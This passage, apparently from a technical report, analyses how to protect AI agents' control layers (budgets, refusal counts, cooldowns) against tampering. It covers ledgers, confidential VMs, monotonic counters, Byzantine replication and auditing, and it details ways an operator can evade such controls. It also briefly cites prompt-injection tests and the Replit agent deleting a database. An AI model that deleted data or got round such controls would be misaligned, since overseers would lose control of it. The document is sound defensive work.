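Companies that already exchange records with each other can get some of this protection without a public log. The Agent Control Protocol has a procedure for requests between two organisations. When a company's agent asks a partner to carry out a transfer, for example, the company signs the request, writes it in its own ledger and sends it. The partner checks the request against its own rules, carries it out and signs an acknowledgement, which both sides write in their ledgers. If no acknowledgement arrives within 300 seconds, the company resends the request up to three times with the same identification number, so that the partner can recognise the repeats.

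Suppose an administrator at the company deletes the request and the acknowledgement, recalculates the chain and signs it again. The company's ledger passes every internal check. But the partner still has the request, signed by the company, and an auditor who compares the two ledgers finds that the company's is missing an entry. The company could only explain this by admitting that it had lost the record or the key. If the two organisations cooperate to deceive the auditor, the comparison reveals nothing, and Fernandez lists such collusion among the protocol's residual risks.

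The partner's copy covers only what reached the partner. It can help restore a spending total, because the partner has a trace of each payment, but not a refusal count, because requests that the company's control layer refused never left the company. Sello has the same limitation, since a bank can't sign a receipt for a call it did not receive.

The company could close this gap by including its current log head in each request, as in *Agent Authenticator*. The partner would then hold a commitment to the company's whole log, including the refusals, without seeing their contents. Alternatively, at the higher conformance levels of the Agent Control Protocol, an organisation lets partners query its ledger and check the chain. A partner that saved the latest hash after each query could later show that earlier refusals had disappeared.

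### Counters that depend on the log

Hashes, heads and witness signatures protect the log, but the Agent Control Protocol scores requests using separate counters in the state backend. An operator can reset those counters without invalidating anything in the log. For tamper evidence to protect enforcement, the decision program must either derive its counters from the log or check them against it before it acts.

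Fernandez already derives one value in this way. The status of a request between organisations, such as "acknowledged" or "rejected", is always derived from the events in the ledger. He forbids implementations from storing it separately, because stored copies can diverge.

The payment agent's counters could work similarly. The decision program would read the five records, verify the chain against a trusted head, add up €7,000 of payments and count three refusals. There would be no separate total to reset, so an operator would have to remove record 5 to end the cooldown early. The log would then no longer match the head, and the program would refuse to act. The verification is essential because if an operator deletes the partner's acknowledgement from an unverified ledger, the derived status simply changes from "acknowledged" back to "pending".

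Reading the history for every decision takes time. The in-memory store in Fernandez's implementation counts requests by reading through an agent's whole list. In a test, each request took about 85 microseconds when a single agent made them all, and 12.5 when they were spread across 100 agents, which kept the lists short. These times do not include verifying a log. A control layer that makes five decisions a second produces 432,000 records a day, and applying a rule that looks back 24 hours could require reading all of them.

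A practical version would verify each record once, when it arrives. The program would keep running totals in memory, along with the log head they correspond to, and replay the log after a restart. This would stop a database administrator from resetting a total, but an administrator of the program's own machine could still do so by changing its memory.

The program can instead keep the counters in the database and check them. It writes the new totals into each log record, so that record 2 contains "€7,000 spent today" and record 5 contains "three refusals" and the end of the cooldown. Before the next decision, it reads the latest record, verifies the signature and compares the totals with the database. If someone has set the day's total to zero, the totals differ and the program refuses. This adds one read and one signature check per decision. Checking only before every *k*th decision reduces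 that work, but an operator who resets the counters just after a check then gets up to *k* − 1 decisions based on false values.

Rhodes and Kang also require a check of the log before work continues. Their validator issues a certificate for each valid task, and the scheduler starts the next step only if it has that certificate. But the validator examines the record of one task at a time, so a daily budget or a refusal count that spans many tasks would need a log that links them.

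Both ways of connecting the counters to the log fail if an operator rolls everything back together. Suppose someone restores the log and the database from a backup taken after record 2. The chain is valid and both show €7,000, and neither contains a refusal. Only a head from outside that covers the later records reveals that they are missing, so the program has to obtain the latest head from someone the operator does not control. (A hardware counter that can't run backwards is another option.)

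Waiting for an outside head limits the speed of the control layer. If each decision waits *d* seconds and the program can work on *w* decisions at once, it can make at most

*w* / *d*

decisions a second. Fernandez's measurements of slow databases agree with this. With ten parallel workers and a total delay of 20 milliseconds per request, he measured about 470 decisions a second, just under the limit of 500. A witness 50 milliseconds away would lower the limit to 200, which is far more than an agent that pays invoices needs. A busier system could fetch a head once a minute and accept that a rollback may go unnoticed for that long.

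A payment must be in the log and covered by the outside head before the next decision relies on that log. Figuera suggests that services send their receipts to the log in the background so the agent does not have to wait. This works for an audit, but a budget calculated from such a log could miss the latest payments.

If a program refuses to act whenever the log and the head disagree, anyone who can damage the log can stop the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu list this as a drawback of failing closed, since every outage becomes a refusal. A legitimate restore from a backup also stops the agent. The company then needs someone with the authority to restart it, and that person must first recover the missing records or decide which limits to apply without them.

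## The view that hardware should shut the operator out

A tamper-evident log gives little protection against someone who controls the decision program's machine, and with it the program's signing key and memory. Some processors can close off a program's memory from everyone else on the machine, including the administrator, by creating a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Intel's older version, SGX, protects parts of programs. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

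### Closing off the memory

Suppose the company in the payment example rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs its control layer there. Each of the provider's servers runs a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read and write all of a customer's memory, so an administrator at the provider could find the day's total and set it to zero.

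*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's chips prevent this. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data when writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back, so an administrator who reads the memory gets only encrypted data.

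Encryption alone does not stop the administrator from putting old data back. If the total was €3,000 in the morning, someone could save the encrypted page of memory that holds it, wait until the agent has spent €9,000, and restore the page. It would decrypt correctly, and the program would read €3,000. Earlier versions of AMD's technology had no defence against this. SEV-SNP adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and the address where the page belongs. When the hypervisor tries to write to a protected page, the chip checks this table and blocks the write. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the chip treats it as not yet accepted by the virtual machine, and the program's next access causes an error. A program that reads its private memory therefore gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

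The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine or refuse to run it. If only the control layer holds the bank password, the agent can't pay anyone while the virtual machine isn't running.

### From measurement to key release

Closing off the memory achieves little if the administrator can choose which program runs inside it. Before the company hands over anything secret, it needs evidence of what is running. Attestation supplies this in four steps:

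1. When the virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor computes a hash of its initial contents, called the measurement.
2. The program inside creates a new pair of keys and requests a signed report. The report contains the measurement, a hash of the new public key, and a random number that the company has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The company checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with that of the program it has approved.
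4. If both checks succeed, the company's key service encrypts the storage key with the new public key and sends it. Only the measured program can decrypt it.

The Secure Processor derives its signing key from a secret that AMD sets in the chip during manufacture. The company can use the same procedure to release the control layer's own signing key and the bank password. If an administrator then starts an altered control layer, its measurement is different, so the administrator gets no keys and the altered program can't make payments.

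The hardware protects data only while they are in memory. As Asad and colleagues point out, software has to encrypt anything written to a disk or sent across a network. Control layers can use authenticated encryption, which adds a check value computed with the key, so that altered data fail the check. A database administrator then can't read the refusal count or replace it with a value of their choice. If the control layer keeps its counters unencrypted in an ordinary database, the administrator can still reset them, however well the chip protects the decision program.

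### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system of this kind built for AI agents. Omega runs many agents and their control layer in one confidential virtual machine. Under its threat model, the attacker controls everything the cloud provider runs, including the hypervisor, the network and the storage.

AMD's chips can divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. In Omega's design, a small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the other components as they start. The orchestrator, which launches agents and passes on their messages, runs one level below, alongside the software that handles storage. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, and the agents have no direct access to the network or the disk.

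The policy engine is part of the orchestrator, so it runs outside the agents' reach. When an agent calls a tool or contacts another agent, the engine checks the destination, the function and its arguments against the policy. It can also limit the number of calls. In one test, planted instructions told an agent to buy a second guitar whenever it bought one, and a limit of one purchase prevented the second. Such a limit depends on a stored count, as the payment agent's budget does.

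For each application, Omega also keeps an action log that includes every tool call and policy decision. It assembles the entries in protected memory and writes them in encrypted batches to storage that the provider controls. Batching saves time, but any entries still in memory are lost if the provider stops the machine.

A user verifies the platform before sending it any data. The signed report covers the monitor, and further measurements cover the software that the monitor loaded and the graphics processor that runs the model. Omega returns each result with the relevant part of the log and hashes of the agent's code, the model, the policies, the input and the result, so the user can confirm that a particular policy was in force for a particular task. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover, Tamarin, to show that a result that passes these checks must come from a genuine Omega instance.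 The proof assumes that the chips' own attestation works.

Omega took 7% longer for each turn of an agent's work than ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than containers. It was 5% to 20% faster than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine. These comparisons leave out the time spent calculating measurements. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for an agent. Omega can reuse most of these attestation results.

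Bodea and colleagues tested five types of attack that use planted instructions to mislead the agent. Without policies, the attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, depending on the type. With policies, none succeeded, although one type required the user to refuse a confirmation request. The tests show that the policies restrain an agent, but nobody attacked the system from the hypervisor, so they don't show whether the hardware restrains an administrator. The prototype also lacks the privilege levels, so it had no hardware barrier between the agents and the policy engine, and it ran without the measured start-up. From a separate test, Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

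### Ethical Hyper-Velocity

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes enforcing the policy while the language model is writing. A model produces text in small fragments called tokens and chooses each from a list of candidates. In this design, a program in a trusted execution environment removes every candidate that would lead to a prohibited action. In the paper's example, a regulator halves the highest permitted dose of a cancer drug to 0.75 milligrams per square metre, and the model can then no longer write a higher dose.

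A remote attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, so the design attests to the current policy only once every 60 seconds and blocks all actions if it can't renew the attestation. Sharma calculates that at 500,000 actions an hour, about 8,194 could go ahead under the old policy before a new one took effect. An emergency signal can make the new policy take effect sooner.

Bodea and colleagues measured a running prototype on protected hardware, whereas Sharma's main evidence is a model in TLA+, the language that Fernandez used for the Agent Control Protocol. The TLC program checked 324 distinct states, with three possible actions and a limit of five on the policy version, and found none in which a prohibited action was permitted. None of the model's variables represents the hardware, an administrator or stored history. Sharma assumes that the hardware is uncompromised, so the check can't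 show whether an operator could get around the hardware. The advertised delay of less than a millisecond is a design target, and Sharma says it still needs testing on real hardware.

Sharma also writes that a breach of the enforcement program would lead to refusals, but an attacker who controls that program has no reason to make it refuse. Sharma concedes elsewhere that running code inside the protected machine would compromise both the policy updates and the token filter.

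### An old copy that decrypts perfectly

SEV-SNP's memory guarantee lasts only while the virtual machine is running. A control layer's history has to survive a restart, so the layer saves it to a disk or database. Encrypting the saved copy doesn't prove that it is the latest one.

Suppose the payment agent's control layer saves its refusal count to disk after every change, encrypted with the released key. At 9:00 the count is zero, and the operator copies the file without being able to read it. By 9:10 the control layer has refused the agent three times and started a cooldown. The operator stops the virtual machine, puts the 9:00 file back and restarts the machine. The program has not changed, so its measurement is correct and the key service releases the same key. The file also passes its check, because the control layer wrote it. The restored file records no refusals or cooldown, so the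 agent carries on. As with a wipe of the counters, the operator can repeat this as often as needed, without breaking the encryption or altering the file.

The operator can also start several copies of the control layer from the same file. Each is genuine and passes attestation. If the file shows that the agent has spent €3,000 of its €10,000, every copy will allow another €7,000. With *N* copies, and a network that directs the agent to each in turn, its total spending in euros can reach

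3,000 + *N* × 7,000.

A monotonic counter, a number that a program can raise but nobody can lower, prevents both attacks. The control layer raises the counter each time it saves its state and includes the new number in the encrypted record. When it starts, it accepts a record only if the two numbers match. In the example, the counter stands at 3 after the third refusal, but the 9:00 record contains 0, so the layer refuses to start. If each copy of the layer checks the counter before every decision, a second copy stops as soon as the first has saved a new record.

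The counter also reveals deletion. If the counter is at 3 but the database is empty, records are missing, and the layer can refuse to act.

A power cut between saving the record and raising the counter can cause problems in either order. If the layer raises the counter first, the cut leaves the counter ahead of the saved record. This looks exactly like a rollback, and the layer stays down until someone intervenes. If the layer saves the record first, the cut can leave a record 4 that never took effect. The layer then restarts from record 3, handles a different request and saves another record 4. Once the counter reaches 4, both records match it, and the operator can choose between them. Storing a hash of the record with the counter solves this, because only one of the two records matches the hash.

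### Where to keep the counter

A counter on the server itself needs permanent memory that the operator can't reset. Such memory is slow to write to and wears out. If it lasted a million writes, a control layer that made five decisions a second and saved its state after each would use it up in less than two and a half days.

Omega numbers every entry in its protected store using a trusted counter and checks the number when it reads the entry back. Bodea and colleagues don't report the overhead of this separately. Among the designs they cite is ROTE, published by Sinisa Matetic and colleagues in 2017, which keeps the counter in the protected memory of several machines so that updates don't wear out permanent memory. Nimble, a later system for cloud services, uses a group of small protected programs that each hold a hash of the latest state.

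With five machines, for example, the control layer can treat an update as complete when three have confirmed it. After a restart, the layer requests the number from all five, waits for three replies and takes the highest. Any three machines include at least one of the three that confirmed the latest update, so the highest reply is current. A machine that restarts loses its number and must get it from the others before it replies. The control layer can use attestation to check that every machine runs the right program, so the design only has to allow for machines that stop or lose their number. Allowing for machines that might send false replies would require a larger group.

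The main drawback is delay, as with an outside log head, and the delay grows with the distance between the machines. The company must also pay for the extra machines.

An operator who controls all five machines can erase the number by restarting them together. A carefully designed system then stops until someone enters a new starting value. That person could enter the number of an old record, so placing the machines with different operators helps the company more than adding machines under the same one.

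Even if the record is current, a cooldown depends on a correct clock. An operator who moved the virtual machine's clock forward by five minutes could end the cooldown without changing the stored state. Newer AMD chips offer a clock that the hypervisor can't alter, but Asad and colleagues describe it as optional, and the attestation report doesn't directly show whether it is in use.

### Attacks on protected hardware

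In 2025, researchers published several attacks that place a small device between the processor and a memory module. Servers are more exposed to these attacks than earlier PCs were. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the move from PCs to servers raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte but removed the encryption's protection against replay. AMD's page table stops the hypervisor from restoring old data, but it can't stop a device that changes what the memory returns.

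KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in the work, says Battering RAM requires limited physical access to a server's motherboard and a device that costs less than €50. The researchers extracted sensitive information from protected servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device can also corrupt or replay encrypted memory under SGX and SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. On such a server, an attacker can again carry out the attack on the day's total that SEV-SNP was meant to prevent. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) places the attack outside the published threat model and announces no mitigation.

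WireTap, published at about the same time, also requires a device on the memory connection of a DDR4 server. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers extracted the attestation key of an SGX machine that Intel's system rated fully trusted. Intel acknowledged the attack but considers it out of scope.

Some of the same researchers then developed TEE.fail, an attack that works on the newer DDR5 memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000. They obtained attestation keys from fully trusted Intel machines and used them to sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia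 graphics processor in another computer as their own. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

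A leaked attestation key is more serious for a control layer than a single replayed value. An operator with the key could run an altered control layer on an unprotected machine and sign a report containing the approved measurement. The company's key service would then release the storage key and the bank password to the altered control layer.

A later attack achieves this on some AMD servers without physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to change the server's firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. The root secret lets the attacker forge a valid report for any firmware version, including one that fixes known flaws. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and issued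 a security brief about it.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Each chip has its own attestation key and certificate, so a company can configure its key service to reject Milan chips. For later generations, the service should accept only chips running current firmware. Shen and Qin also describe earlier flaws that gave the host's software some of the power SEV-SNP is supposed to remove. One of them, CacheWarp, let an attacker roll back the state of a running virtual machine. AMD has issued updates for these flaws, but a server remains vulnerable until its operator installs them.

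### Who can still interfere

With SEV-SNP, a company no longer has to trust the provider's hypervisor, its management software or the staff who run them. But it does have to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware, key management and certificates, so Asad and colleagues write that a deployment concentrates trust in one party instead of spreading it across many.

The company also has to trust whoever guards the server. In most clouds, the same firm runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so a company relying on SEV-SNP's threat model trusts the provider's physical security but not its software administrators. This is reasonable if different employees do the two jobs. TEE.fail, for example, requires both access to the memory modules and control of the kernel, so a technician without administrative rights would have to gain those rights or find an accomplice. The separation is weaker in a small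 company whose only administrator also has the key to the server room.

The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it works correctly. Suppose a policy limits calls to a payment tool but misspells the tool's name when counting them. The count stays at zero, and attestation confirms that this faulty policy is in force. Similarly, if a control layer accepts remote logins, an administrator with the password works inside the protected memory, where the chip treats the administrator's commands like any other part of the program. To exclude its own administrators, the company has to build the virtual machine without such a login.

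Someone must also decide which measurement the key service accepts. That person can approve a version that ignores the refusal count, and its attestation will be genuine. Hardware protection therefore moves much of the power over a control layer from the people who run its servers to the people who release its software. The table shows what each party can still do, assuming the counters are stored encrypted outside the virtual machine and no one can log in to it.

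| Party | Confidential virtual machine only | With a trusted counter as well |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's software administrator | Can restore old state, run several copies or stop the layer | Can stop the layer |
| Database administrator | Can delete records or restore old ones | Can stop the layer |
| Person with physical access to the server | May read or replay memory, or forge attestation | The same |
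| Person who approves the measurement | Can install a different control layer | The same |
| Chip maker | Can forge attestation | The same |

Defenders of the approach reply that physical attacks are a small part of the problem. Most privileged operators work through software, often from another building, as do people who steal passwords. This fits the known incidents, in which Muneeb Akhter at Opexus and the Replit agent deleted databases through ordinary commands, without touching a server.

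The reply is sound but limited, because neither of them was a cloud provider's administrator. A confidential virtual machine would not have stopped either of them if their credentials had worked inside it. To exclude operators like them, the company must also encrypt the state before it reaches the database and remove administrators' logins from the control layer. With a trusted counter, a deletion like the one at Opexus would then stop the agent instead of giving it a clean record.

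A company can guard against physical attacks by restricting which machines it accepts. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain networks, which anyone could join with their own hardware, have begun to check that a server is in a secure cloud, and that others are introducing lists of approved processors. A company with a few control-layer servers could easily keep such a list. Protected machines cost 10% to 20% more than ordinary ones, according to Sharma. That is a small expense for a company whose agents make payments.

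## The view that no single operator should hold the state

Hardware can exclude the people who run a server, but the chip maker and whoever approves the control layer's program can each still change its decisions alone. Another approach is to divide the state among several parties so that none can change it without the others. A company can keep copies of its records under different administrators, have one party check another, or require two people to approve certain commands. In May 2026, researchers at Northeastern University published tests of the first two methods on SAGA, the system that decides which AI agents may contact each other.

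### How SAGA uses its central Provider

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed the system to give people control over who can reach their agents. Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's. Bob has registered with the Provider, the central service, which confirmed through an outside identity service that he is human. He has also registered his agent, with a contact policy and a supply of one-time keys. The contact then takes four steps:

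1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for access to Bob's agent.
2. The Provider checks Bob's policy and a counter of earlier contacts. If both allow the contact, it sends the address of Bob's agent and one of the one-time keys, and updates the counter.
3. The two agents use the key to compute a shared secret. Bob's agent then issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. Alice's agent sends its messages directly to Bob's agent, with the token attached. When the token runs out, it has to ask the Provider for another key.

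The Provider does not handle the agents' messages, and it cannot compute their shared secret because it holds only their public keys. But each new token depends on the policy, keys and counter in the Provider's database. Resetting the counter lets Alice's agent make more contacts than Bob allowed, just as resetting the payment agent's total lets it spend more.

Syros and colleagues accept that the Provider may look at the data it handles, but they assume that it follows the protocol and that nobody can tamper with its records.

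### Sixteen attacks from inside the Provider

Laws and colleagues dropped that assumption. They built a replicated version of SAGA, which the original paper had only sketched, and carried out 16 attacks from its three components. The table sorts the attacks by their effect.

| Effect | Protocol manager | Access control engine | Database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a legitimate user out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
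| Admits a user without an identity check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaks private data | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Blocks or alters an owner's changes to an agent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Allows forbidden contact | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Prevents permitted contact | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

Eight of the attacks mainly violated integrity, meaning that data or decisions were false. Six violated availability, by denying service to someone entitled to it, and two violated confidentiality.

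In one attack, the database applied an owner's policy change to a different agent and reported success. In another, it returned a policy that allowed all contact, so the access control engine let a forbidden agent through even though it was working correctly. The protocol manager could also raise the contact counter by too much, which would use up an honest agent's allowance early.

The totals depend on which attacks the researchers chose to try, so they do not measure how often each would happen. To simulate a compromised database, the researchers placed a program between an uncompromised database and the rest of the system and used it to alter the data passing through. The tests therefore show what a compromised component can do, but not how hard it is to compromise one.

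### Why ordinary replication does not help

The Provider's components already run as several copies, which use Raft to stay in agreement. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, which is designed for servers that fail by stopping. If *f* of 2*f* + 1 copies stop, the remaining majority still includes a copy with the latest change.

In Raft, one copy, the leader, handles all requests and sends the others the entries to write. If another copy has an entry that conflicts with the leader's log, it deletes that entry and everything after it. This repairs the logs after a crash, but it also lets a dishonest leader remove true records from honest copies. For example, if three copies hold the payment agent's three refusals, a dishonest leader can report that there are none or make the other two copies replace their records. All participants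 must operate in good faith, as Blanton (2026) notes in a lecture on Raft.

A component has a Byzantine fault if it behaves arbitrarily, for example by sending false data, instead of stopping. Recent designs for agents often don't cover such faults. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a protocol that divides a budget among agents that delegate work to each other. If the reply to a payment gets lost, the protocol keeps the amount reserved until it has proof of the outcome, so another agent can't spend the same money. This keeps spending within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and network failures. But Zhu and Wang list tolerance of Byzantine infrastructure as a non-goal, and their database is part of the trusted computing base.

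### Why false replies require 3*f* + 1 copies

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain how many copies a system needs if some may send false data. Let *n* be the number of copies and *f* the number that may be faulty. The system can't wait for every reply, because the faulty copies may never answer, so it has to proceed after *n* − *f* replies. But the copies that have not answered may be honest and merely slow, in which case *f* of the replies it has received may be false. The true replies outnumber the false ones only if

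(*n* − *f*) − *f* > *f*,

which means that *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

If one of three copies is dishonest, the decision program might receive two replies about the payment agent, one reporting three refusals and the other none, and be unable to tell which is true. With four copies, it can wait for three replies, at most one of which is false.

The copies must also agree on the order of requests. In Castro and Liskov's method, one copy proposes a number for each request, and the copies exchange messages stating which request they received under that number. They proceed only if 2*f* + 1 of them report the same request and a second round of messages confirms this. Among four copies, any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which is honest. Since an honest copy never confirms two different requests under the same number, the dishonest copy can't get two versions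 of the history accepted. Honest copies carry out the requests in order before they reply, so one that has fallen behind doesn't answer from an old state. The program that sent the request accepts a result once *f* + 1 copies have returned it.

Running copies of the control layer under different operators works only if every copy produces the same result from the same input. Spending limits and refusal counts meet this condition, as long as the copies use one agreed time for each request. Language models generally do not meet it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that classical Byzantine methods assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, whereas the output of these agents varies and their reasoning is opaque. A company can therefore protect its counters and fixed rules this way, but not a control layer that uses a language model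 to judge each request.

### What Byzantine replication costs

For their Byzantine version, Laws and colleagues used BigchainDB, a database that tolerates false replies from some of its copies. This version handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as the ordinary replicated version. One reason is that when every copy writes to every other, a round takes *n* × (*n* − 1) messages, or 12 for four copies and 90 for ten. Under Raft, only the leader writes to the other copies, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of copies.

 

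Castro and Liskov reported a much smaller loss of performance, with their Byzantine file service running only 3% slower than an ordinary one. Their figure measures the time for a typical series of file operations, while the SAGA figure measures how many requests a busy system can handle. Laws and colleagues also compared two different database products, with all the copies on one computer, so some of the loss may come from BigchainDB itself. But their performance tests replicated only the database, and a Byzantine version of the other components would add to the loss.

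The loss matters less to someone waiting for an agent to finish a task. Laws and colleagues timed three tasks with agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider in the United States. The Provider's part took 0.32 seconds in the ordinary version and 2.45 seconds in the Byzantine one. The totals below are sums of their figures, in seconds.

| Task | Model's thinking time | Messages between agents | Total, ordinary | Total, Byzantine | Increase |
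|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 8.3 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 23% |
| Filing an expense report | 18.6 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 11% |
| Writing a blog post | 34.3 | 0.9 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 6% |

SAGA's agents contact the Provider only when they need a new token, whereas a control layer checks every action. If each check added 2.1 seconds, an agent that made 20 tool calls would take about 42 seconds longer. That delay is acceptable for paying invoices, but not for a service that must answer customers immediately.

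### A monitor with its own copy of the state

The remedies that need fewer resources keep the ordinary replicated Provider and check it for signs of false behaviour. In the monitored version, a trusted program in front of the Provider records all requests and replies. A separate program called the verifier receives this record, reads the changes in the database, and uses both to maintain its own model of what the database should contain.

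The verifier checks that every successful request has a matching database change and that every change has a matching request. It also checks each permitted or refused contact against its model. If a database administrator reset the payment agent's total to zero, such a verifier would find a change that no request explains. If the database merely reported a false total, the next payment over the limit would contradict the verifier's own figure.

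A request and its database change reach the verifier at different times, so the verifier waits for a set time, the window *W*, before treating a missing match as suspicious. A short window causes false alarms, while a long one delays the discovery of real attacks. Laws and colleagues model the normal delay with a log-normal distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are much longer, and choose *W* so that only a small share of honest changes arrive later. For a Provider on the US east coast and a database on the west coast, a window of 100 milliseconds practically eliminated false alarms, but a more distant database needs a longer window.

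Laws and colleagues tested the system with a malicious controller (the protocol manager and access control engine together) that corrupted some of the requests. The monitor detected every attack after a brief delay, and the system kept about 95% of its original throughput. However, the test did not include a malicious database. The prototype also read the database through ordinary queries, to which a malicious database could return false results. Laws and colleagues suggest that a production version read the files on the disk instead.

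Their security analysis assumes that the attacker does not control the verifier. If the database administrator also runs the verifier, one person controls both copies of the state.

### Users who test the Provider

Users can also check the Provider without any special access. In the audited version, they regularly make requests to which they know the correct answer:

- They register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider must reject.
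- They register an agent, revoke it, and try to reach it.
- They register two agents whose policies forbid contact, and try to connect them.
- They register two agents whose policies allow contact, and try to connect them.

The time this takes to reveal an attack depends on how often the attacker interferes. Let α be the probability that the Provider attacks a given request, and *q* the probability that a check reveals the attack. A single check then reveals something with probability α*q* and nothing with probability 1 − α*q*. If a cycle has *m* independent checks, the probability that at least one reveals an attack is

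*s* = 1 − (1 − α*q*)^*m*.

The expected number of cycles until the first discovery is 1/*s*. If a new cycle starts every δ seconds, the expected time is therefore

δ / [1 − (1 − α*q*)^*m*].

In the test, the attacker interfered with 30% of requests, and cycles started every 15 seconds. The attacker left the identity check alone, so only three of the four checks could reveal an attack, but they always did when one occurred. This gives *s* = 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and an expected time to detection of 15 / 0.657, or about 23 seconds.

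An attacker who interferes less often stays hidden for longer. The same formula gives about eight minutes for interference in 1% of requests and about 83 minutes for 0.1%. Laws and colleagues also derive the highest attack rate that still leaves a given chance of going undetected. With all four checks effective, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of staying hidden for one minute can interfere with only about one request in 150.

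The formula fits an attacker who interferes with requests at random. An operator who wants to free the payment agent needs to reset only that agent's counter, perhaps only once. Checks with newly registered test agents would still all give correct results. To detect the reset, the company would have to test the payment agent's own history, for example by sending a harmless request during a cooldown and confirming that the control layer refuses it.

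The method also fails if the Provider can recognise the auditors, because it can then behave correctly towards them and cheat everyone else. Laws and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use ordinary accounts and software and to vary the timing of their checks. Throughput fell to about 85% of its original level when audits made up a quarter of traffic.

### Stronger protection for some agents

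The hybrid version divides users and agents among several independent Providers, called shards. Sensitive agents use a shard with Byzantine replication, and the others use shards with monitoring or only ordinary replication. Compromising one shard exposes only that shard's data, roughly 1/*n* of the total if there are *n* shards.

Laws and colleagues calculated an average delay of 0.63 seconds across one Byzantine shard and nine monitored ones, about twice that of ordinary SAGA. An agent on the Byzantine shard still waits about 2.5 seconds, while the other agents wait much less. All traffic also passes through a router that chooses the shard. Laws and colleagues do not analyse an attack on this router, but a compromised router could drop requests or send them to the wrong shard.

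| Remedy | Throughput | Provider's delay | Effect on an attack | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine replication | About 1% | 2.45 s | Prevents false data and decisions | At most *f* of 3*f* + 1 copies are compromised |
| Monitoring | About 95% | About 0.33 s | Reveals it shortly afterwards | Nobody has compromised the verifier or its records |
| Client auditing | About 85% | About 0.33 s | Reveals repeated attacks in time | The Provider can't recognise auditors |
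| Hybrid | Depends on the mix | 0.63 s on average | Depends on the shard | The router works correctly |

For the payment agent, monitoring offers the most protection for the resources it requires, as long as someone other than the database administrator runs the verifier. Byzantine replication is justified if even one false decision would be unacceptable. A company that makes a few hundred payments a day can easily tolerate the lower throughput, but it also has to find independent people to run the copies.

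### Copies that fail together

Tolerating up to *f* compromised copies gives little protection if one event can compromise them all. Castro and Liskov assume that copies fail independently. They write that for this to hold against attackers, each copy should run different implementations of the service and the operating system and have a different root password and administrator.

Suppose that each of four copies has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that an attacker must compromise at least two to defeat the protection. If the copies are independent, the chance of this is about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. But if all four accept the same administrator's password, and there is a 1% chance that someone steals it, the chance is at least 1%, and the company is no safer from that thief with four copies than with one.

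| What the copies share | How they fail together |
|---|---|
| An administrator or password | One person or thief can change every copy |
| A cloud account | Its administrator can delete every machine, even in different regions |
| A software build | One flaw exposes every copy, and one bad update reaches them all |
| A building | Someone with physical access can reach every server |

Different software is the hardest of these to arrange. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a later commentary with the same title as Castro and Liskov's paper, notes that separate teams can write separate versions of a program, but that this is difficult and developers tend to make similar mistakes. Laws and colleagues add that Byzantine protocols are hard to implement correctly, and that bugs in them have caused the kind of vulnerability the protocols are supposed to prevent.

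The delay of 2.45 seconds also applies only if all the database copies are on the same local network. Copies in one place exchange messages quickly, but they are more likely to share a building, an administrator and a cloud account. If a company spreads them among different operators in different cities, every round of messages takes longer.

### More copies, more places to leak from

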